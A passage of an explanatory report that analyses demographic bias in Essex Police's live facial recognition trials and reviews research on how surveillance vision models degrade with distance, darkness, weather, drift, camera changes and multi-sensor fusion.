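$$\frac{90.8-87.6}{\sqrt{1.5^2+1.5^2}} = \frac{3.2}{2.1} \approx 1.5$$

The gap is less than two standard errors, so it is not statistically significant. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of participants, so the same gap would have been significant with about 1.7 times as many people. With the participants it had, NPL could not reliably detect a gap smaller than about four points. The study therefore could not rule out chance, but this does not show that the software treats both groups alike.

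At threshold 40, the gap in recognition rates between Black and white participants was again 3.2 points (97.4% against 94.2%), but here NPL found statistically significant variation by ethnicity. Nearly everyone was recognised at that setting, so results varied less from person to person and the standard errors were smaller.

The gap between Black and white men at threshold 55 is also larger than NPL's conclusion suggests. It is about three times its standard error, and chance would produce a gap that large roughly 0.2% of the time. NPL compared all six combinations of ethnicity and gender in a single test, which can fail to detect one large gap. Picking the most extreme of 15 possible pairs exaggerates the evidence, but multiplying the probability by 15 to correct for this still gives only about 4%.

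However, more Black participants attended on 28 July than on the other days, and TPIR was highest that day. NPL says this contributed to the differences it observed, so part of the apparent ethnic gap may be due to good conditions at Piccadilly Circus.

Cambridge found a significant difference with fewer than half as many people, partly because its gap was larger. The gap needed for significance depends on how repeated walks by the same person are counted. For example, a ten-point gap between Black participants, who made up 24% of the observations, and everyone else would be four times its standard error if all 2,251 observations were independent. It would be only 1.2 times its standard error if each actor was always recognised or always missed, because there would effectively be only 188 observations.

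The spread of NPL's results suggests that ten walks by one person carried about as much information as three walks by different people. If that was also true in Chelmsford, a ten-point gap would be about twice its standard error, which is borderline significant. Neither study is conclusive alone, but both found a difference in the same direction, which makes a real difference more likely than NPL's conclusion implies.

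### Being found and being mistaken for someone else

A higher TPIR for Black people affects people on the watchlist. Bland told Wilding and Booth that an offender who passes Essex's cameras is more likely to be identified if they are Black. Police have a reason to look for that person, so the alert itself is not a mistake, but it is unfair that a white person wanted for the same offence is more likely to walk past unidentified. Essex also puts missing people on its watchlists, and for them the disadvantage is reversed, because those the software recognises less often are less likely to get help.

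A higher FPIR harms people whom the police have no reason to stop. NPL found much larger differences in FPIR, and Black women were the worst affected. The table gives NPL's results for men's TPIR and women's FPIR, measured with the full list of 180,000 pictures.

| Threshold | TPIR, Black men | TPIR, white men | FPIR, Black women | FPIR, white women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 98.6% | 94.1% | 10.24% | 0.24% |
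| 45 | 97% | 92% | 5.02% | 0% |
| 50 | 96% | 89% | 2.67% | 0% |
| 55 | 94% | 86% | 0.83% | 0% |
| 60 | 92% | 83% | 0.33% | 0% |

Lowering the threshold narrows the gap in TPIR but widens the gap in FPIR, which is why the two teams gave opposing advice. The Cambridge researchers suggested a threshold below 55, which would find more people, and more evenly across demographic groups. NPL judged the software inequitable at 50 with a list of 18,000 pictures, because false alerts then disproportionately affected Black women. NPL gave more weight to the FPIR gap because it considers a false alert generally worse for the person concerned than a missed identification.

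At a threshold of 55, NPL found no significant difference in false alerts between groups, but seven alerts are too few to reveal one. The group averages imply that one Black woman set off five of the seven in ten walks, presumably because she resembled someone in the custody pictures. An average FPIR hides this kind of harm, since most people will never set off a false alert while a few may do so every time they pass.

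The Cambridge data have the same weakness. Four of the six false identifications involved Black people. This would happen by chance about 3% of the time if the six were independent, but the evidence is weaker if one person accounted for several of them. The researchers called the finding "suggestive rather than conclusive", according to Briefly. The force's impact assessment, however, records that no disparity exists in incorrect identification.

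NPL's report also uses "equitable" in a special sense, which allows a significant difference if its consequences are negligible. With 1,800 pictures and a threshold of 45, NPL expects a false alert for about one in 2,000 passages by Black women and observed none for white women. It still rates this setting as equitable because the rate is below one in 1,000.

The mix of faces on the watchlist also affects who gets false alerts, because false matches are more common between people of the same sex and ethnicity. NPL's custody pictures were split equally among Black, Asian and white people, so a list with a different mix would distribute false alerts differently. Essex Police do not normally record the ethnic make-up of their watchlists, according to their *Live Facial Recognition*. The force reviewed its past alerts and arrests and found no disparity, but such a review can't detect whether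 the system misses some groups more often than others, because the people it misses do not appear in the records.

### Do other algorithms show the same pattern?

The 2022 video came from an earlier evaluation that National Physical Laboratory (2023) carried out for the police in London and South Wales, using software by the Japanese company NEC. That evaluation supported a threshold of 0.6 or above to keep false positive rates equitable. According to Biometric Update, Essex Police at first planned to use the same threshold, although they had bought Corsight's software. Scores from two companies' software may not be comparable, so a threshold that is fair for one algorithm may not be fair for another.

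The widest differences are in the algorithm that police have used to search stored images in the Police National Database. At a lower setting, NPL found false positives in 5.5% of searches for Black people, 4% for Asian people and 0.04% for white people, which makes a false match about 140 times as likely for a Black person as for a white person. Policing Insight cites NPL data in which police database searches return the correct identity in 99% of cases. Both findings can be true, because the 99% rate measures only how often searches correctly identify people who are in the database, not how often they falsely match people who aren't.

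The US standards institute NIST found differences between demographic groups in most of the algorithms it tested in 2019. EPIC's *APA Comments* says Black people were typically 100 times as likely as white people to be misidentified, although results varied between algorithms, and that women were two to five times as likely as men. The factor of 100 is the top of the range NIST reported, which started at about 10.

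Newer algorithms can do much better. Corsight gave Essex figures that it attributed to a July 2022 NIST test, with false match rates of 0.11% for Black women, 0.10% for white men, 0.07% for Black men and 0.05% for white women. The highest rate is more than twice the lowest, although Jennings describes the gap as only 0.06 percentage points. Subtracting small rates makes any difference between them look small.

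These figures are also a poor guide to performance on the street, because they come from comparing pairs of pictures at a setting where about one pair in 1,000 falsely matches. With 2,000 pictures on a watchlist, that setting would flag about 86% of innocent passers-by, so police have to use a much stricter one, where the differences may not be the same. NIST held no information to support the accuracy figures Corsight cited, according to Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks*.

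Higher false positive rates have already caused harm outside policing. The American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition to look for shoplifters, and its staff confronted customers over false matches. Federal regulators banned the chain from using the technology for five years and noted more false positives in stores serving mainly Black and Asian communities, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*.

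### The pause and the restart

Essex Police stopped using live facial recognition on 26 August 2025. The force told journalists that it paused because of the potential bias in the Cambridge results, but Jennings says it stopped to investigate after three false alerts in the previous nine days. The public learned of the pause only in March 2026, from an audit by the Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection.

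Essex Police blames poor watchlist pictures for all of its false alerts. This fits the alert on 18 August 2025, when the picture was a file of only 1.9 kilobytes. It fits the one on 26 August less well. That picture was a side view of a missing child, but the file was more than twice the recommended size. The match scored 75, while no false alert in NPL's test scored above 61. A higher threshold would have prevented this alert only if the police had set it so high that they missed many of the people they wanted.

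After the pause, Corsight raised the minimum size of a live face from 50 to 60 pixels and set a minimum of 100 pixels for watchlist pictures. These changes should reduce false alerts but may also increase misses, since the software now ignores some faces it used to compare. The company also adjusted the algorithm to reduce the bias. According to Vibe 107.6's *Essex Police pauses use of live facial recognition cameras*, the force believes this has corrected the problem. If so, the system now in use differs from the one Cambridge tested, and perhaps from NPL's version too.

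Deployments resumed in April 2026, still at a threshold of 55. The government's police science adviser, Paul Taylor, had advised against raising it because the system would miss more offenders. He thought the force could lower it to 51, but that finding 1.7% more people might not justify increasing false alarms by 0.23%. The 0.23% appears to come from NPL's list of 180,000 pictures. With a list of 2,000, the increase would be about one false alert per 39,000 faces. His doubt about lowering the threshold still holds, because wanted people are so rare that the change would probably still add more false alerts than finds.

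### What does a record of no false alerts prove?

By late July 2026, Essex had scanned more than 353,000 faces in 22 deployments since the restart, with 173 correct alerts, 57 arrests and no false alerts, according to Corsight AI's *AI Is Transforming Frontline Policing Across the UK* (2026). The absence of false alerts limits how high the FPIR can plausibly be, but doesn't show that it is zero.

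Suppose each passage has an independent probability $p$ of raising a false alert. The probability of none in $n$ passages is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A trial at Holyhead in Wales scanned 7,500 faces and produced no false alerts. The statistical rule of three divides three by the number of scans to give a 95% upper bound, so this result shows only that the false positive identification rate is probably below one in 2,500. The National Physical Laboratory predicted a rate of one false alert in 57,000 for a short watchlist. A system with ten times that rate would still have had a good chance of producing none in the trial.

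For Essex, the bound is about one in 118,000. NPL's predicted rate would have produced about six false alerts, with about a 0.2% chance of seeing none, so the real rate on the street seems to be lower than NPL predicted. One reason may be that Essex's crowds include a larger share of white people, for whom NPL recorded no false alerts at this threshold. The street system may also get fewer usable faces, which would reduce both the false matches it makes and the number of wanted people it finds.

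The bound is less reliable than it looks because the passages aren't fully independent. The same people may walk past many times. Essex Police also list one deployment with no incorrect alerts but one "incorrect intervention". If that was really a false alert, the upper bound rises to about one in 74,000.

The clean record is also much weaker evidence for minorities. If 5% of the faces belonged to Black people, the record covers about 17,650 of their passages, and the upper bound on their error rate is one in 5,900. The overall record could look excellent even if the error rate were many times higher for Black passers-by than for everyone else.

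Older totals also need care, because sources disagree on how many faces were scanned. Essex Police report four false alerts in 76 deployments and "more than 108,000 faces", while Jennings gives 2,586,230 faces for the same number of deployments and false alerts. These totals imply false alert rates of about one in 27,000 faces and one in 647,000. The larger total is more believable, since the Southend deployment alone scanned 39,401 faces.

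These records, like London's log, cannot give a TPIR. Officers usually discover a false alert when they check the pictures or talk to the person, but a miss leaves no record. This imbalance encourages police to keep making the system stricter.

The system has produced 173 correct alerts since the restart. It missed about 21 passages by people on the watchlist if its TPIR was 89%, or about 168 if it was 50.7%, and the published log would look the same in either case. Thirty volunteers, each on the watchlist and each walking past once, would be enough to distinguish these rates, because the system should recognise about 27 of them at the higher rate and about 15 at the lower one.

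## What happens when the light, the weather or the camera changes?

A surveillance system usually performs worse when conditions change, either because the image lacks the detail the system needs or because its software wasn't trained to use that detail. More light or a longer lens can supply missing detail. Better training can help the software use the detail already in the image, but it can't recover a face that covers only a few pixels.

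### How a picture loses detail

Distance spreads the same pixels over more of the scene. Yee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SynDORBench*, simulated a typical fixed security camera with 1,080 rows of pixels and a wide-angle lens. If the image is $h$ pixels high and the lens takes in a vertical angle $\theta$, the pixel density at distance $D$ is:

$$\text{pixels per metre} = \frac{h}{2D\tan(\theta/2)}$$

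Doubling the distance therefore halves the pixel density. This camera gives 187.5 pixels per metre at 5.4 metres and 43.8 at 23 metres, so a face 16 centimetres wide shrinks from 30 pixels across to seven. The European standard behind the test specifies 250 pixels per metre for identifying a stranger, which this camera achieves only within about four metres.

In low light, each pixel collects fewer photons, and the count varies randomly by about its square root. A pixel that collects 10,000 photons therefore has 1% noise, while one that collects 100 has 10%. A longer exposure collects more light but blurs moving people. Someone walking across the view at a normal pace moves nearly five centimetres during an exposure of a thirtieth of a second, which smears their face by more than a quarter of its width, whatever their distance from the camera.

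Rain adds bright streaks and a pale veil. Smoke and fog replace some of the light from the scene with light scattered by the air:

$$I = Jt + A(1-t)$$

Here $J$ is the light from the scene, $A$ the light from the haze, $t$ the share of scene light that gets through, and $I$ what the camera records. *AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026) used this model to test software that searches drone images for missing people. In its thickest smoke, $t$ averages about a quarter, so the contrast between a person and the background falls to about a quarter of its clear-air level. Noise and rain also make compression more damaging, because random speckle takes a lot of data to encode.

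### Why can software fail on a picture that people can read?

A model learns whatever patterns separate the categories in its training pictures. Some of these patterns are fine textures, which compression can remove without people noticing. A slight blur can destroy them too.

Image changes that look mild can do more harm than changes that look severe. Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, in *VLM-RobustBench*. A light blur like that of frosted glass cut accuracy by 8.1 percentage points on average, while strong darkening cut it by only 1.6. Turning the picture upside down did more harm than 39 of the 42 other changes at their highest severity.

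Yee and colleagues also asked one person and a set of models to name what a simulated figure was doing, then scored how close each answer was in meaning to the correct one. At 5.4 metres the person scored 0.94 and the best model 0.84. At 23 metres both scored 0.83, presumably because the picture no longer showed the detail that had given the person an advantage.

People are no longer generally better than AI models at recognizing objects in distorted images. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) showed 19 people objects obscured by unusual distortions, such as mosaics and overlaid shapes, and found that the best models matched or beat the best participants. However, cameras often run much smaller models because the processor beside the camera has limited power.

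### How a corruption benchmark works

In engineering, corruption means non-deliberate damage to a signal. The standard way to test how a model handles it comes from ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They took a clean test set from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and applied 15 types of corruption, including noise, blur, snow, fog and compression, each at five severity levels. This made 75 damaged versions of the test set with the same correct answers. Researchers run a trained model on all of them and compare the results with its score on the clean pictures. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the test corruptions, since the aim is to see how a model handles damage that wasn't in its training data.

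Fog is harder than a small change in brightness, so they divided each model's error rate $E$ by that of an older model, AlexNet, summed over the severity levels $s$:

$$\text{corruption error} = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s}^{\text{model}}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

ResNet-50, a later model, had an average error on corrupted pictures that was 77% of AlexNet's. But its error on clean pictures was also lower, at 23.9% compared with AlexNet's 43.5%, and corruption added about as much error to both models.

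ImageNet-C is now a weak test of how models handle unfamiliar images because, as Li and colleagues point out, models trained on billions of web pictures have already seen plenty of blur and compression. A police force buying a camera system should care how the model handles kinds of image damage that nobody anticipated, though it may not care whether the model copes with fog because it generalises well or because it trained on fog.

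Surveillance tests need some extra rules. Vinaykumar and Kamasani choose each detector's threshold on clean pictures and keep it fixed, as an operator in the field would. *CrowdCC* (Hasan and Peng, 2026), a benchmark for crowd-counting software, adjusts the correct count whenever a corruption hides some of the heads, so that models aren't penalised for missing people who are no longer visible.

### Absolute and relative robustness

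Schiappa, Biyani and colleagues (2022), in *A Large-scale Robustness Analysis of Video Action Recognition Models*, give two simple scores. If $A_c$ is accuracy on clean data and $A_p$ accuracy on damaged data, both in per cent, then:

$$\text{absolute robustness} = 1-\frac{A_c-A_p}{100} \qquad \text{relative robustness} = 1-\frac{A_c-A_p}{A_c}$$

In SynDORBench's daylight scenes, the accuracy of YOLO11x, a widely used object detector, at detecting a person falls from 95.06% at 5.4 metres to 53.49% at 23 metres, a loss of 41.57 points. With the closer view as the clean condition, its absolute robustness is 1 − 0.4157 = 0.584. Its relative robustness is 53.49/95.06 = 0.563, so it keeps 56% of its close-range accuracy.

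The absolute score can make a bad model look robust because the model has little accuracy to lose. In the same test, the accuracy of SmolVLM2-500M, a tiny model, falls from 23.49% to 11.53%. Its absolute robustness is 0.88, far better than YOLO11x's, although the model misses nearly nine people in ten. Its relative robustness is 0.49. Buyers need the accuracy figures to make much use of either score.

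### What SynDORBench found

SynDORBench contains about 54,000 questions about computer-generated pictures, each with one figure in a desert, a field or a ship wharf. Yee and colleagues varied the distance, light and camera angle separately so they could tell which one caused a failure. They tested YOLO11x and 17 vision-language models, all small or old by the standards of late 2026, and treated accuracy below 80% as too low for practical use. The table shows how often three of the models answered correctly when asked whether a person was visible.

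| Model | Day, 5.4 m | Day, 10.8 m | Day, 23 m | Night, 23 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11x | 95% | 85% | 53% | 47% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99% | 96% | 74% | 60% |
| Gemma 3n E2B | 100% | 99.7% | 99% | 79% |
| Always answering "yes" (calculated) | 100% | 100% | 100% | about 67% |

The last row shows a weakness in the test. Every picture contains a figure, and the researchers labelled only the night pictures for whether people could make it out. By day, "yes" appears to be the right answer every time, so the test can't detect false alarms. Another model, Gemma 3 4B, scored 94.7% at 5.4 metres across all lighting, but its macro-F1 was only 50.4. Macro-F1 gives equal weight to pictures with and without a visible person, and a model that almost always said yes would get about the same score. YOLO11x had a macro-F1 of 50.2.

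Gemma 3n's advantage looks real. The accuracy and macro-F1 figures imply that at 23 metres at night it detected about 69% of the people a human could make out, against 21% for YOLO11x, and neither raised many false alarms. But the night labels are imperfect, because the researchers labelled 2,000 pictures by hand and trained software to label the rest, with about 90% accuracy.

Night-vision processing, which brightens and cleans up dark pictures, raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy at 23 metres from 60% to 75% but raised YOLO11x's only from 47% to 50%. The processing is applied after capture, so it can reveal only detail that the sensor recorded.

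### Faces, darkness and crowds

*GaitFace* (Komaty, Luevano and colleagues, 2026) tested four face matchers on 70 volunteers at 100 metres. With a zoom lens, faces were about 210 pixels wide and the matchers missed 0.4% to 2.5% of true matches. Without zoom, faces were 18 pixels wide. From a third-floor camera, the equal error rate (the error rate at the threshold where misses and false matches are equally common) was then 37% to 44%, compared with 50% for guessing. From the ground floor, the best matchers found about 80% of true matches after combining 40 frames, at a threshold meant to allow 1% false matches, which is far too lax for a police watchlist.

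In low light, a detector can miss everyone. When Vinaykumar and Kamasani cut the light to about 1/22 of normal, equivalent to dim dusk, all three of their detectors found nobody. A measure that doesn't depend on the detection threshold gave the same result, so lowering the threshold wouldn't have helped. In 300 real night pictures, only 2 of 759 people were detected. Heavy rain reduced recall by at most 11% on one of their two picture sets. People look tiny from a drone and wilderness has no street lights, so a city camera should do better, but the operator would still see no sign on the screen of anyone it missed.

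Blur and poor exposure increase the errors of crowd-counting models the most. Hasan and Peng tested 26 models with 23 corruptions and found that counting errors rose by an average of 99% when the distant part of the scene was out of focus, 86% when bright areas were overexposed and 84% in haze, but only 11.5% with shadows. In three of the four picture collections, the model that counted best on clean pictures was not the best on corrupted ones, so a buyer who compares scores on clean pictures may choose the wrong model.

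Most of this damage is simulated and applied one kind at a time. On a real winter evening, darkness, blur and compression can occur together, a combination Hasan and Peng didn't test. Wind may also spoil the sound.

### Slow changes

Drift, a gradual shift away from the conditions of the original test, is harder to notice than a sudden fault such as a spider's web across the lens. Dirt builds up, trees grow, the winter sun sits lower and people put on coats. Kshirsagar also lists calibration drift, a slow change in a sensor's readings, among the reasons models fail in the field.

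Maintenance can cause a sudden change that is just as hard to notice. If a worker moves a camera from five metres away to ten, every face loses half its width in pixels, although the live picture may look fine. A new camera brings a different sensor and different compression. A new processor can also affect accuracy, because engineers often store a model's numbers with less precision so that it runs on a small chip. Hasan and Peng found that 8-bit versions lost more accuracy to corruption in some cases and less in others. A force that changes its hardware should therefore repeat its accuracy tests, even if the supplier says the model is the same.

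The benchmarks above measure damage at a given moment, so they can't show how fast a system drifts. Drift can be too slow to notice from one month to the next. Suppose a system starts by finding 90% of people on its watchlist and loses 1% of its remaining performance each month. After two years it finds $0.9 \times 0.99^{24}$, or 71%. A monthly test with 30 volunteers has a standard error of about five points, so it can't detect the fall of less than one point since the previous month, but it can detect the 19-point fall since installation. Testers should compare each result with the original one, and repeat the test in different seasons and at dusk.

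### Recognising a person on another camera

Person re-identification software has to cope with a change of camera every time it runs. Like a face matcher, it turns each picture into a set of numbers, and training makes these numbers similar for pictures of the same person. Given one picture, it ranks all the stored pictures by their similarity to it.

Researchers score the ranking in two ways. Rank-1 accuracy is the share of searches in which the top result is correct. Mean average precision (mAP) also depends on how high the other correct pictures rank. If a search has three correct pictures and they rank 1st, 4th and 10th, the precision at those ranks is 1/1, 2/4 and 3/10, which gives an average precision of 0.6. The mAP is the mean of the average precision over all searches.

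Accuracy drops sharply at a new site. *Person Re-ID in 2025* (Balasubramanian, 2026) tested CLIP-ReID, a model trained on pictures from 15 cameras. Its mean average precision (mAP) was 66.2% on that collection, 50.6% on pictures from a university campus, 38.6% on pictures from an underground station and 13.9% on a set with many partly hidden people. Some of these collections are harder than others, so the move to a new site explains only part of the loss.

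Holding the test pictures constant gives a better comparison. *VisDrone-ReID* (2026) reports that one type of model scored an mAP of 41.4% on drone pictures after training on a campus collection, and 66.6% after training on the drone collection itself. This 25-point gap may still overstate the effect of the site, because the drone collection is larger and covers several categories of object, while the campus collection contains only pedestrians.

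The way people walk is not yet a good substitute for their appearance in identifying them. Komaty and colleagues tested gait recognition on 70 volunteers across different sessions and walking directions, and the best models' first guesses were correct no more than 29% of the time on average.

Like the 99% figure for police database searches, rank-1 accuracy covers only people who appear in the stored pictures. Someone who leaves a building through a door with no camera may not appear in them, and the top result is then always the wrong person. Only a threshold, or a rule that lets the system decline to answer, can prevent that false match.

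### Two genuine clips and a false journey

Tracking software uses such matches to build each person's route through a building. Its linking errors are either false joins, which combine two people's routes into one, or broken tracks, which split one person's route in two.

Eurasia Review's *When AI Cameras Invent A Journey Nobody Took* gives a hypothetical example from a hospital. At 8:14 a camera records someone entering the pharmacy, and at 8:20 another records a nurse crossing the lobby. No camera covers the corridor between them. If the software matches both clips to the same person, a security officer may conclude from two genuine clips that the nurse came from the pharmacy, even though no camera recorded that journey. Conversely, a broken track can hide the route of someone who did enter a restricted room.

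Errors also accumulate along a route. If each link between cameras is correct 95% of the time and errors are independent, a route across ten cameras has nine links and is entirely correct only 63% of the time ($0.95^9$).

Two common scores for tracking are IDF1 and HOTA. To calculate IDF1, the scorer pairs each reported route with at most one real person, in whatever way gives the most correct sightings. If $C$ is the number of correct sightings under that pairing, $R$ the number reported and $T$ the true number, then:

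$$\text{IDF1} = \frac{2C}{R+T}$$

HOTA combines detection accuracy, which measures whether the system found the people, with association accuracy, which measures whether it linked their sightings correctly:

$$\text{HOTA} = \sqrt{\text{detection accuracy} \times \text{association accuracy}}$$

For each correctly detected sighting, association accuracy takes the sightings that the reported route and the real person's route have in common and divides them by all the sightings in either. It then averages the results. (The full HOTA score also averages over several standards for how precisely the system must locate each person.)

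Neither score distinguishes between the two linking errors. For example, the hospital system could join five pictures of the person at the pharmacy and five of the nurse into one route, or it could split ten pictures of one person into two routes of five. Detection would be perfect in both cases.

| | False join | Broken track |
|---|---|---|
| IDF1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| HOTA | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Share of the reported route that belongs to the person | 50% | 100% |
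| Share of the person's sightings that the route includes | 100% | 50% |

The last two rows, which HOTA calls association precision and association recall, do distinguish between the errors. Buyers should ask for them, or for a plain count of each error as Eurasia Review recommends, because a false join can lead to an innocent person being accused. They should also check which cameras the test covered. Eurasia Review notes that MOTChallenge, a well-known tracking benchmark, tracks people only within a single camera's view and gives them a new identity when they leave and return.

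### Which remedies work?

Data augmentation means adding artificially damaged pictures to the training data. It helps when the artificial damage resembles real damage, which is hard to achieve. Vinaykumar and Kamasani trained their detectors on moderately dark pictures and raised recall in the darkest simulated ones by 0.06 to 0.19, but the gain didn't carry over to real night pictures. *CVBL-CCTV-Face Dataset for Real-World Face Enhancement and Recognition in Surveillance* (2026) reports a similar result for faces. Training on artificially degraded pictures gave the best recognition of the methods tested, but the models still performed poorly on real surveillance footage. The benefit also depends on the type of model. In Schiappa and colleagues' tests on real videos, training on damaged clips helped an older kind of network but did little for a newer one, which was already more robust.

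Adjusting a system to its site can mean retraining it on local pictures or only resetting its threshold. The drone results suggest that retraining can help a lot. But a model that adapts to one site often learns features peculiar to it and then does worse elsewhere, according to the survey *Domain Generalization for Person Re-identification* (2025). The site also changes, so the adjustment has to be repeated. Researchers are trying to make retraining easier. *AIDA-ReID* (2026) describes a way to adapt a model without access to its original training pictures, and *Vision-Language Attribute Disentanglement and Reinforcement for Lifelong Person Re-Identification* (2026) tests whether a model can learn five collections in turn without forgetting the earlier ones. Resetting the threshold is simpler, but it reduces misses only by increasing false alerts, or the reverse.

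Image-quality checks, such as Essex's minimum face size, reject poor pictures before matching. *A Lightweight Face Quality Assessment Framework to Improve Face Verification Performance* (2025) describes a check, built from security footage of 600 people, that keeps faces close to the camera and turned towards it. A stricter check may also make the system miss more people it should recognise, so operators should record the share of faces rejected. A rise in that share would be an early sign of a dirty lens or fading light.

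Image quality is hard to define in a way that predicts errors. *Surveillance Facial Image Quality Assessment* (2026) points out that a picture that looks poor to a person may still be good enough for face recognition software. Simple measurements such as contrast can also mislead. In Vinaykumar and Kamasani's tests, the thickest smoke and dust reduced contrast almost equally, but on one set of pictures the same detector found 39% of people in the smoke and only 6% in the dust.

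Sharpening images with software after capture has helped little at long range. *Person Recognition at Altitude and Range* (2025) reports that, at a false positive identification rate of 1%, a face recognition system missed 52.4% of the people it should have found. Restoring the images first reduced the miss rate only to 49.9%.

A zoom lens made a much larger difference in Komaty and colleagues' tests, because it captured detail that the other cameras missed. Faces in its images were about 12 times as wide in pixels, but with the same sensor, that magnification would cover only a twelfth of the scene's width. A city that wants to identify people at 100 metres would need many more cameras or have to watch a much smaller area.

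## Does adding a second kind of sensor make perception more robust?

A second kind of sensor makes a system more robust if the two fail at different times and the software still works when one fails. A thermal camera can find people in the dark, when a colour camera can't. But a storm can degrade both cameras at once, and many detectors trained on both kinds of image do badly when one is missing.

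### Early, intermediate and late fusion

Software can combine two signals at different points between the sensor and the alert. Early fusion combines the raw signals. With a colour and a thermal camera, for example, the software can add the thermal image to the red, green and blue channels and feed all four to a single network. The network can then use fine relationships between them, but only if the two cameras' images line up almost pixel for pixel.

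In intermediate fusion, a separate network turns each sensor's signal into features, which are numbers that describe shapes, textures or sounds, and a joint network combines them. In late fusion, each sensor has a complete detector, and a simple rule combines the detectors' decisions. Late fusion works best when a sensor is dead because the other detector doesn't depend on it, but it can lose weak evidence. For example, a faint flash and a faint bang may each fall below their detector's threshold, even though they would be convincing together.

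Tang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Omni Survey for Multimodality Analysis in Visual Object Tracking*, call these pixel-level, feature-level and decision-level fusion. Other researchers use the labels differently. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models*, use "late fusion" for a design that merges features, which most engineers would probably call intermediate fusion.

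Wang and colleagues compared these designs on road scenes recorded with a camera and LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. They scored each design by mean average precision (mAP), which rewards a detector for finding objects without raising false alarms. The camera alone scored 0.322 and LiDAR alone 0.238, while early fusion scored 0.361 and merging the features later scored 0.350. With only 202 test scenes, the small gap between the two fused designs may be due to chance. These scores are all from undamaged data, so they show that a second sensor improved accuracy but don't measure robustness to bad conditions.

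### Two detectors and a storm

Suppose a camera and a microphone are each used to detect gunfire. Each misses 10% of gunfire events and raises a false alarm in 1% of clips without gunfire. If their errors are independent, the system's performance depends on the rule for combining their outputs. The last column assumes that one clip in 1,000 contains gunfire.

| Rule | Missed events | False alarms | Precision |
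|---|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | 10% | 1% | 8% |
| Alert if either detects something | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| Alert only if both do | 19% | 0.01% | 89% |

Suppose two sensors make independent errors, and each misses 10% of events and has a 1% false alarm rate. If the system alerts when either sensor detects an event, it misses only 1% of events, but it raises a false alarm whenever either sensor does. If it alerts only when both sensors detect an event, the false alarm rate falls to 0.01%, but it misses every event that either sensor misses. The second sensor can therefore reduce misses or false alarms, but neither rule reduces both.

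Errors are rarely independent, because the same weather affects both sensors. Let storms fill a tenth of the time, and let each sensor miss 60% of events during them. To keep the average at 10%, each must miss about 4.4% the rest of the time. If errors are still independent within each kind of weather, the share of events that both sensors miss is:

$$0.1 \times 0.6^2 + 0.9 \times 0.044^2 \approx 3.8\%$$

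A system that alerts when either sensor detects an event now misses nearly four times as many events as before, although each sensor's average miss rate is unchanged. About 95% of those misses happen in storms, when the system misses 36% of events.

In general, if $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two miss rates in a given set of conditions and bars mark averages over all conditions, then:

$$P(\text{both miss}) = \bar{m}_1\,\bar{m}_2 + \text{cov}(m_1, m_2)$$

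The covariance measures how much the two miss rates rise and fall together. In the storm example, it adds 2.8 percentage points to the 1% expected from independent errors. The covariance can also be negative, and this possibility is the best argument for combining different kinds of sensor. If a colour camera misses 2% of people by day and 18% at night, and a thermal camera does the reverse, the two cameras miss the same person only 0.36% of the time.

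False alarms can also coincide, as when a firework produces both a flash and a bang. If a tenth of each detector's false alarms come from things that set off both, requiring both to agree gives a precision of about 43%, instead of the 89% it would give if their false alarms were independent.

*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) warns that engineers can't assume neural networks fail independently, even when they use different data, although its tests didn't cover sensors as different as cameras and radar. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) also describes faults unrelated to weather, such as software that freezes or delays the data before fusion. A buyer should therefore ask how many events both sensors miss in bad conditions, since nobody can calculate this from their separate averages.

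### Damaging the picture and the sound together

The corruption benchmarks for cameras damage only pictures. *AVROBUSTBENCH* (Maharana, Kushwaha and colleagues, 2025) damages video and sound at the same time and in matching ways, using 15 paired corruptions at five severities each. Five are digital, such as random noise and compression. Six are environmental, including rain, which adds drops to the picture and the sound of a downpour. Four come from human activity, including "smoke", which adds a grey haze with sirens and alarms, and "interference", which tilts the picture and silences parts of the sound. At the highest severity, the added noise is as powerful as the original sound.

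They applied these corruptions to the test sets of four video datasets. The table shows the results for two audio-visual models, CAV-MAE and TIM, at the highest severity, averaged over the 15 corruptions.

| Collection | Videos | Model | Clean | Both signals damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AudioSet-2C | 16,742 | CAV-MAE | 49.9 (mAP) | 32.0 (mAP) |
| VGGSound-2C | 14,046 | CAV-MAE | 65.5% | 35.5% |
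| Kinetics-2C | 3,111 | CAV-MAE | 88.1% | 58.2% |
| EpicKitchens-2C | 205 | TIM, naming objects | 67.3% | 49.4% |

CAV-MAE's accuracy on VGGSound-2C depended heavily on the type of damage, falling to 17.3% with compression but only to 54.9% with interference, perhaps because interference leaves some of the sound intact.

Thirty volunteers recognised about 89% of a sample of 30 badly damaged clips. They chose from 20 labels, whereas the model had to choose from 309, so the test doesn't measure the gap between people and software. But it shows that most of those clips still contained enough information to recognise the action. None of the four collections consists of surveillance footage, so the benchmark is better evidence of how fused models fail than of how often a street system would fail.

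The researchers also damaged each signal separately.

| Damage | CAV-MAE on VGGSound-2C | CAV-MAE on Kinetics-2C |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.5% | 88.1% |
| Video only | 56.0% | 75.5% |
| Sound only | 50.5% | 81.0% |
| Both | 35.5% | 58.2% |

On VGGSound-2C, damaging only the video lowers the score by 9.5 points, and damaging only the sound lowers it by 15.0. Damaging both lowers it by 30.0 points, more than the 24.5-point sum of the separate losses. On Kinetics-2C, the separate losses add up to 19.7 points, and damaging both again lowers the score by about 30.

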